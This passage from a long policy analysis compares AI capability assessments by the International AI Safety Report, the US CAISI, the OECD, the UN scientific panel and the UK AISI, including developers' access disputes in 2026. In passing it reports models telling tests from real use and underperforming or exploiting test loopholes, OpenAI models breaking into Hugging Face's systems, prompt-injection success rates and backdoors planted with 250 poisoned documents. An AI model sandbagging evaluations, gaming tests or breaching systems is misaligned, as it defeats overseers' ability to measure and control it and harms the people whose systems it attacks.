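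According to the technical supplement, models that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks, which is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. On the curve METR uses to estimate time horizons, success rates of 50% at 2.5 hours and 80% at 25 minutes give a slope of about 0.77 and imply a success rate of about 41% at four hours. The lower figure may come from raw results on the few four-hour tasks in METR's set, but the supplement does not explain it.

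The choice of figures also affects the apparent speed. Going from 18 minutes to two hours in a year implies a doubling time of about 4.4 months, as does going from 40 minutes to two hours between January and August. At the 80% rate, going from 10 minutes to half an hour in a year implies about 7.6 months. Both doubling times are upper limits, because the reports give "over" two hours and "under" 10 minutes. The International AI Safety Report quotes a doubling time of seven months, which METR calculated from data going back to 2019.

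The second edition assumes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, and projects that they could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Starting from half an hour at the end of 2025, that rate gives about 58 hours at the start of 2030, or a little over seven working days. Doubling every 4.4 months would give about 960 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work. The faster rate comes from a single year and may not last. A planner would still want to see both projections, but the second edition presents only the slower one.

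### Why the Key Updates began, and what the first one found

The First Key Update came out in October 2025, nine months after the first edition. Its foreword gave the pace of the field as the reason. The chair and lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained more fully the same day in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that capabilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates". People get used to each advance, so they find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. A regular publication that compares the present with a fixed date corrects for this.

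The main finding was that, by October 2025, many of the biggest gains came from steps after *pre-training*, the first stage of building a model, in which developers feed it large amounts of data. Until 2024, most progress had come from pre-training with ever more data and computing power. In the later steps, developers taught models to work through problems in stages by rewarding correct answers, and let them use more computing power on each question. The gains were largest where software can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. A government that tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of this progress, although developers also trained the four largest models to date in 2025.

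Bengio and colleagues set these gains against results from more realistic settings:

- In customer service simulations, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks.
- In a simulated software company, they completed 30% of 175 office tasks.
- On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.
- When testers rephrased benchmark questions, the scores of reasoning models fell by as much as 65%.

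Productivity studies had mixed results. Developers at large companies completed 26% more tasks with an AI tool that suggests code. In a smaller trial, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer with AI. The trials tested different tools on different people, so both results could be right.

The Update then covered several risks, including biological weapons. The strongest measured result in that area was that a model outperformed 94% of the specialists tested at troubleshooting virology experiments. The Update also pointed to decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to release new models with extra safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had no proof that their models could help a novice make a weapon, but they could not rule it out. Such decisions are evidence of a company's uncertainty, and a cautious company might add the same safeguards to a harmless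 model. The Update acknowledged that many studies in this area lacked peer review or independent replication, and that experts still disagreed about how much AI would help a realistic attacker.

On cyber security, the writers relied partly on a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which was 95–100% confident that AI would make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. The lead authors' article added that models' success rate at reproducing known software vulnerabilities rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. But the Update described significant weaknesses in models' ability to carry out a whole attack without human guidance. It called people working with AI the main near-term threat and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

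The section on oversight was the most tentative. In a small number of experiments, models had recognised that researchers were testing them and produced misleading answers, for instance by underperforming. Almost all the evidence came from laboratories. In the second edition, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote more firmly that it had "become more common" for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. That is a large change in four months, but the second edition gives no rate, so readers cannot tell how much more common the behaviour had become.

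### The second update, and the silence after it

The Second Key Update, published in November 2025, covered safeguards and risk management. Developers increasingly combine several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor use after release.

Each layer was weak by itself. AI developers reported that attackers given ten attempts got past defences against *prompt injection* (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) about half the time. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be only about 7% per try, so a safeguard that looks strong against one attempt can be poor protection against a persistent attacker. Other researchers found that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger, whatever the model's size. Further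 training on fewer than 100 examples could undo efforts to make open models forget dangerous knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues also reported that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions the companies plan to use as their models improve. The number had more than doubled in 2025, but it does not measure whether the plans work.

In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described the aim as "continually" giving decision-makers timely updates. No third update seems to have followed. On 1 June 2026, the Australian government still described the October report as the first of two since January 2025, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) calls the November report the second of two. By December 2026, ten months had passed since the second edition,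 a month longer than the gap that prompted the First Key Update.

### The evaluation gap and uneven abilities

The International AI Safety Report's main warning about capability figures concerns the *evaluation gap*, the difference between how a system performs in tests and how it performs, or causes harm, in use. The second edition gives several reasons for this gap. Some benchmarks are out of date, some cover narrow tasks, and some contain questions that appeared in models' training data, an overlap that most developers neither track nor disclose. In one analysis, models' answers overlapped word for word with problems in SWE-bench Verified by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks.

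Real work also has requirements that automated tests don't check. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A model's score when it works alone also doesn't reliably predict how well a person will do with its help.

These examples all suggest that tests exaggerate what AI can do, but tests can also understate it. Results depend heavily on how testers phrase a question, so a failed test cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model may also hide such an ability if it recognises that it is being tested. Readers therefore cannot correct for the gap between test results and real ability by lowering every score. The second edition does not estimate the size of this gap in either direction, probably because few studies measure the same skill both in a test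 and at work.

Abilities are also uneven, or "jagged", as the report calls them. A system may solve hard problems and fail at easier ones. Leading models did well on graduate-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. Performance was just as uneven across cultures. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. The report doesn't give a single average score because it would hide such differences.

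The International AI Safety Report lists things that "most experts agree" AI could or could not do. It cites no survey, so the claim seems to be the writers' own reading of expert opinion. One item on the "cannot" side, independently carrying out projects that take several days, already needs qualifying, because GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in runs that typically lasted almost two days.

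### Disagreement and the scenarios to 2030

Where experts disagree, the report usually describes both positions without choosing between them, and sometimes adds numbers. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI forecasting experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These numbers are more informative than a statement that experts disagree, because they show that neither group thought the acceleration likely, that both took it seriously, and that part of their disagreement was about how good AI would become at research.

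For the longer term, the writers worked with the OECD on four scenarios, all of which they considered plausible.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What would lead there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, with errors and substantial human support | Current methods reach their limits, or investment falls sharply | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off around 1960 |
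| Progress slows | Useful assistants that keep track of longer tasks and correct some mistakes | Developers keep scaling up, but returns shrink and shortages bite | Antibiotic discovery after its best decades |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do month-long professional tasks on a computer under high-level direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and new algorithms arrive | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
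| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in mental work and pursue broad goals on their own | AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The third scenario is roughly what an unchanged trend would produce. If the length of task that AI can complete, half an hour in late 2025, kept doubling every seven months, it would reach a month of full-time work towards the end of 2030. The first scenario now needs revising because it assumes that progress stopped after 2025, while AISI's tests show large gains in hacking ability during 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

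The report assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios, and its writers report little agreement on which is most likely. A minister can use the scenarios for planning by checking whether a policy would work in all four. But they are little help in judging whether the writers understand the field, because almost any outcome in 2030 will fit one of them.

Two sets of numbers in the second edition's forecasts are inconsistent. The summary of the chapter on 2030 gives a 125-fold increase by 2030 in the computing power used to train the largest models, but the chapter's text gives fivefold growth a year, reaching roughly 3,000 times today's level. At fivefold growth a year, a 125-fold increase takes three years and a 3,000-fold increase takes about five. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computing power needed for the same result, improves about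 threefold a year, with a range from two to six. They then write that progress at the upper end would cut the computing power needed by 10 to 100 times by 2030. Four years at the upper end would cut it by about 1,300 times, while the lower and middle estimates give 10 to 100. Neither error changes the scenarios, but both make near-term progress look slower than the underlying estimates imply, and the more than 100 experts who reviewed the report did not find them.

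### Is the report too slow or too cautious?

The evidence that the International AI Safety Report is out of date is stronger than the evidence that compromise among its many contributors blurs its findings.

The report is sometimes imprecise. The Second Key Update put open models less than a year behind closed ones, and a few weeks later AISI narrowed that to four to eight months. The writers don't need anyone to sign off on the text, so compromise between governments is not the obvious cause. Condensing seems to cause more of the imprecision, because the chapters often make precise claims that become vague in the summaries, as when "80% of the time" becomes "reliably".

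The report's wording is also calmer than the views of its chair, Yoshua Bengio. In Transformer's interview at the launch, *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. The second edition describes the same developments without making that comparison. Sceptics of AI risk might trust it more as a result, though readers who share Bengio's concern might find it too mild.

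The lag is harder to defend. The First Key Update's statement that AI had significant weaknesses in carrying out whole cyberattacks was out of date six months later, when Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. The two-hour task length was also soon out of date, as METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate has wide uncertainty, but the increase is clear.

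The second edition stated in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI repository Hugging Face. In September, Bengio said as co-chair of the UN panel that "all three" conditions for losing control had come together in a real system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the report had defined loss of control as a situation with no clear way back, and people did stop the attack. Still, anyone who relied on the February statement would have been badly prepared for the attack.

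Old figures also keep circulating. In September 2026, after a launch at Daystar University, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* still gave Kenyan readers the figure of 700 million weekly users.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that it is a static snapshot of a moving field, and notes that nobody maintains a comprehensive, continuously updated account of AI capabilities. It argues that policymakers face a timing problem too. AI changes quickly while evidence of harm accumulates slowly, so governments may choose measures that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The report calls this the *evidence dilemma* and sees its role as showing how strong the evidence is at a given date.

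That is a reasonable defence of a yearly report, and slowness has some benefits. The report also records AI failures in office work, on Ethiopian culture and in helping experienced programmers, which rarely make news. But the Key Updates were meant to address the lag, and none seems to have appeared in 2026, when the lag mattered most.

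## How do US, OECD and United Nations assessments compare?

Three other official bodies report on what AI can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how far individual models trail the best American ones. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, rates AI against human abilities. The United Nations panel summarises published evidence for all UN member states. Each uses a different unit, so their results are hard to compare with each other or with those of the two main series.

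### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes evaluations of individual models, many of them Chinese. In an early evaluation, it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

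CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard cyber security challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
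| PortBench | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and doctoral-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
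| Overall score | All five fields, equally weighted | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculates the overall score with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

*θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the difficulty of the task. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the full record of passes and failures, which lets CAISI put models on one scale even if they have not all attempted the same tasks.

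On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives it about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, we expect GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI plotted the scores of the strongest American and Chinese models by date to estimate the gap between them in months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

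The two estimates differ because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. It did much worse on the cyber benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek included in its technical report. A single figure for the lag therefore averages a near-zero gap in mathematics with a large one in cyber security.

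CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which gave some protection against choosing tests that suited its conclusion. It also kept PortBench private and used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders could have seen, so DeepSeek V4 Pro is unlikely to have learned the answers in training. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

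Outsiders cannot fully check CAISI's evaluation because it had not yet published its promised description of PortBench. It also estimated DeepSeek's cyber score, where the gap was widest, from a subset of the tasks. Eight months seems the better estimate for unfamiliar tasks and tasks that require using tools, while DeepSeek's estimate of two months is closer for mathematics and science questions.

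The choice of tests affects the estimate much more than statistical error does. If American models gained about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, they improved by roughly 58 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's 28-point error margin for DeepSeek V4 Pro equals about half a month of progress. Switching from CAISI's tests to DeepSeek's moves the estimate by six months.

CAISI also capped the models' computing at one million weighted tokens on PortBench and the cyber benchmark. Such caps tend to hold back the strongest models most, so the gap on those two tests may be larger than measured.

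One CAISI result favoured DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. Across the seven benchmarks, V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so governments had some evidence before anyone could download the model.

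One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a known flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The test records how far the model gets, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

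Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Its 32% score must therefore reflect progress on earlier stages rather than full exploitation of a third of the flaws.

The other test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step cyber range with about 20 machines. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5.

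Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is stronger evidence of a gap. The single success still shows that a model whose developer was about to publish its weights could sometimes complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network without human help.

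The two institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber ability. Its position is less certain than the other models' because its score came only from ExploitBench, while theirs came from more tasks in more areas. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. AISI planned to repeat its own open-model comparison on Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

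The institutes measured what the models can do, with the safeguards on the American models switched off. The public versions of the American models have those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models could therefore be much smaller than the measured one, or even reversed.

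### What a lag measures

CAISI's lag is the time between the public releases of an American model and a Chinese model that score about the same. It does not show how long the Chinese company would need to match the best current American model, since progress may speed up or slow down. It also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

A lag between countries can also be a lag between open and closed models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are Chinese and open-weight, while the American models they trailed are closed. For misuse, it matters mainly that anyone can download the weights, and for national advantage, it matters who built the model. The same estimate of the lag can be used for both concerns until an American company releases a leading open model or a Chinese company keeps the weights of its best model private.

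Two governments can reach different results for the same model. On its cyber tests, AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models. CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind overall. Cyber security was one of DeepSeek's weakest fields, so AISI's figure should, if anything, have been the longer one. The two bodies used different tasks and different ways of matching models, so both figures depend on the method as well as the model.

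National competition affects which questions CAISI asks. Its charts have one line for American models and another for Chinese ones, and the evaluations described here assessed Chinese models using American models as the reference. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation also raised concerns about censorship and the growing use of Chinese models. These are reasonable questions for an American agency, but they are about competition and security, and the answers don't show whether American models have comparable faults.

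The word "lag" also presents capability as an achievement, but in cyber security a high score means a model is better at breaking into systems. The July assessment could equally have opened with the finding that American models would be the most dangerous of those tested if their safeguards failed or someone switched them off.

The timing made the competitive interpretation more likely. On 17 July, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for international cooperation on AI instead of a "solo performance by a single country". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says Washington and Beijing spent the following week arguing about whose models other countries should use, while the more important news was the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face.

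CAISI's measurements are still fairly reliable, and it published the cost result that favoured DeepSeek. But a government outside the US-China rivalry would probably learn more from the absolute findings, such as Kimi K3 completing an attack in one of ten attempts, than from how many months one country is behind the other.

### The OECD's levels of human ability

The OECD designed its AI Capability Indicators, released in beta on 3 June 2025, for officials who work on jobs and education. Six of the nine scales cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (including awareness of one's own thinking), and learning and memory. The other three cover vision, handling objects and robotics. Neither AISI nor CAISI tests object handling or robotics.

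Each scale has five levels. According to the OECD, level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as information retrieval by Google Search. Level 5 means that AI can simulate every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a definition of artificial general intelligence.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales with the OECD, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. On each scale, the experts give AI the highest level at which its performance is "robust and reliable". They use formal tests where these exist and otherwise rely on competitions, studies of single systems and their own judgement. They rely on judgement most for creativity and social interaction, which lack established tests. Each rating describes the state of the art across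 all kinds of AI, so a single system may not reach the rated level on every scale.

The OECD's reliability requirement is stricter than a time horizon at 50% success, because it excludes tasks that a model completes only half the time. This makes the ratings a better guide to whether an employer could hand over a kind of work to a model. It also makes them slow to reflect new abilities, which can be dangerous even when unreliable because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

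The OECD argues that human abilities change little over time, so its scales should stay useful as benchmarks become too easy. That is an advantage, but five broad levels cannot show how fast AI is improving. A system may get much better without reaching the next level, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from unequally spaced levels. The human standard also varies, since some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert.

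The biggest weakness of the OECD ratings is their age. Experts finalised them in November 2024, months before AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts, but no revised ratings seem to have appeared.

The OECD has instead extended the scales to occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares AI's abilities with the requirements of different jobs and finds that some are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes the resulting AI Capability Gap Index. If the index still relies on the 2024 ratings, it will understate how exposed office work has become.

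### The United Nations panel

Under General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 2025, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without recommending policies. The panel is limited to non-military matters, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments. Two are American and two are Chinese, whereas the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* has no member nominated by the United States. The UN panel aims for broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

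The United Nations (2026) called the *Preliminary Report* of 1 July the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI. That description is generous, since two full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* had already come out. The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world, because its members come from every region and the General Assembly appointed them.

The panel ran no tests. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives these figures for capability:

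- The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to Scale AI.
- On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, according to Epoch AI.
- On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, also according to Epoch AI. The figure covers the first three of the benchmark's tiers.
- The length of certain software tasks that the best systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The underlying data come from METR.

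The last figure, "four to seven months", appears to combine a slower past doubling rate with a faster recent one, rather than being a margin of error. The panel's chart, adapted from Epoch AI, shows METR's time horizons doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months since. Doubling every seven months gives 3.3-fold growth in a year, while doubling every four months gives eightfold growth. If the recent trend continues, the faster end is the better guide for planning the next year.

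The *International AI Safety Report* relies on the same three organisations, and AISI also uses METR's data. The UN panel cites the report, for example on AI's gold-medal results in mathematics, and Bengio helps to lead both groups. When the UN panel and the report both describe rapid progress, they are largely relying on the same evidence.

The panel had only about three months between its first meeting and publication, and some claims lost precision on the way to the summary:

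- The main text describes laboratories that run their own experiments as producing more than ten times as much *data* on new materials. The summary turns this into a more than tenfold increase in the *speed of discovery*.
- The main text says that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary drops the United States and changes the date to 1945.
- The panel writes that AI developers reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI, but its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive.

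The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds most on subjects the other reports barely cover. It gives far more attention to who can build and use AI, reporting that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. It also covers failures outside English that American and British trend lines would not have revealed. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers, machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

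The panel is more cautious than AISI in its conclusions about biological misuse. It lists the risk that private groups could use AI to make biological weapons among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and it treats the military side of the question as outside its mandate.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish a report in 2027 that the UN describes as the panel's first comprehensive one. Before then, the panel plans to issue briefs, which may cover subjects such as child safety and the environment. Consulting outside experts, which the panel had little time to do for its first report, could catch errors like those above.

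### Joint testing by the international network

Government testing bodies have also tried to agree on how to test. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

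The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had run three joint exercises by July 2025. In the first, members tested the same model on two software platforms to see how differences in method affected the results. The network's account focused on lessons about testing rather than the model's scores. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third covered AI agents, with tests on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. AISI lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, but not the United States.

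The network's exercises address the lack of shared testing methods, which affects every report here, though they do not track progress. AISI and CAISI estimated different lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro partly because they have no common test. If the network's members agreed on methods, readers could tell whether a difference between two countries' figures came from the models or the testing.

| Publication | Publisher | Evidence | Unit of progress | Models named? | Frequency |
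|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | AISI, part of the UK government | Mainly its own tests | Task length, success rates and scores relative to specialists | No, though AISI's later posts name them | One edition so far; AISI promised more |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Independent writers under Bengio, commissioned by the UK government | Published research | Benchmark scores and task length | Sometimes | Roughly yearly, with two Key Updates in 2025 |
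| CAISI evaluations | CAISI, part of the US government | Its own tests | Overall ability score and months behind the American frontier | Yes | Irregular, usually after a notable release |
| AI Capability Indicators | OECD | Existing tests and expert judgement | Five levels on each of nine scales | No; ratings describe AI in general | One beta version; the update planned for early 2026 has not appeared |
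| *Preliminary Report* | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Published research | Benchmark scores and task length | Rarely | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between |
| Joint testing exercises | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Tests by several governments' institutes | None; the aim is better methods | Not the focus | Three between November 2024 and July 2025 |

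## How much do the reports depend on developers' access?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees, and no British law requires developers to agree. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that AISI had not seen, and the White House reportedly asked American companies to hold back others. AISI regained access in October. The *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations panel don't need access themselves, but many of the results they cite come from developers or from testers who needed a developer's help.

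### What AISI gets, and what it goes without

Developers give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access through an API, which lets testers send instructions to a model and receive its replies while the model stays on the company's computers. AISI tests a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, which may not be the version the public later uses. AISI noted that some checkpoints also had different safeguards from the public versions.

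Those safeguards can lower the scores. If a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks but its safeguards block a fifth of its attempts, it will score 40% and look less skilled on a chart. The Trends Report does not show which scores came from models with weaker safeguards. If companies gave AISI such versions more often over time, part of the rise in its charts is due to better access, and nobody outside AISI can tell whether this happened. Scores without safeguards, however, overstate what an ordinary customer could get a model to do.

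An API gives testers no access to a model's internal activity, which AISI's deception probes need. For closed models, testers usually see only the text a model produces. This is partly why AISI relied on reading transcripts for its finding that no model had deliberately underperformed without being prompted to.

AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, meaning it cannot train them further on specialised data. A hostile user might fine-tune a model to stop it refusing requests or to teach it a missing skill. Without fine-tuning, AISI cannot tell whether a model that failed a task would have succeeded after a few hundred more training examples. The UK government anticipated this problem in 2023, when it listed secure methods of fine-tuning among the tools the new institute might provide. Developers have a reason to be careful, though, since AISI itself warns that fine-tuning access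 can create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

AISI's token caps and basic scaffolds also lower its scores, but developers are only partly responsible for these limits. AISI sets the caps itself, and better access would not remove them. Developers do influence how much time AISI has to improve its scaffolds. AISI's improved cyber scaffold took two weeks of work, and AISI has no time for that if a company hands over a model a few days before launch.

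All these gaps except the one in safeguards push measured capability down, so the scores are best read as minimums. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, although success in one setting is weak evidence about a different one. A minimum is still useful to an official who wants to know whether a danger exists, but it is much less useful for measuring a trend, because the difference between the minimum and the true level may change from year to year.

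### The agreements

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, before it announced any of the agreements below.

| Date | Parties | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2024 | British and American institutes | Joint testing, sharing of research and model access, and exchange of staff |
| August 2024 | American institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after public release |
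| 13 September 2025 | AISI with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary work on model security, already under way |
| 11 December 2025 | AISI with Google DeepMind | A research memorandum that expanded earlier work |
| 5 May 2026 | AISI with Microsoft | Tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on society's resilience |

The entries on the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) list of posts describe topics for joint work, but mention no minimum testing period before a release and no penalty for a company that withholds a model. The list also has no entry for an agreement with Meta or xAI, though AISI may have unannounced arrangements.

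Developers seem to give the deepest access for testing safeguards. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 on their work with both institutes, and that AISI had described "deep system access" from the developers. By July 2026 AISI was also attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents. Companies benefit from this work because they can fix the flaws AISI finds. They benefit much less when AISI measures how dangerous their models would be without safeguards, so voluntary access probably favours safeguard tests.

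The American institute, CAISI, relies on similar agreements. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Under a partnership announced in February 2025, the data company Scale AI built it a private test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models answered most questions even when they recognised the possible misuse. Government testers can run a test like this on models already on sale without special permission from the developer, but they would get the results only after release and with the public safeguards switched on.

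### September 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended access to both, as Kumari explains in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American organisations, and AISI was testing it by late July.

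Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and AISI did not receive it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

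Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models. Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict that.

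The dispute was public for less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

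Politico's sources said the administration asked the companies to withhold models, but *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated report published by NDTV Profit, says the administration told them to. The NDTV Profit report also repeats Bloomberg's claim that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding its latest Mythos model. De Zoete's letter is consistent with that claim, since "nobody outside the US has it" describes the decision without explaining it.

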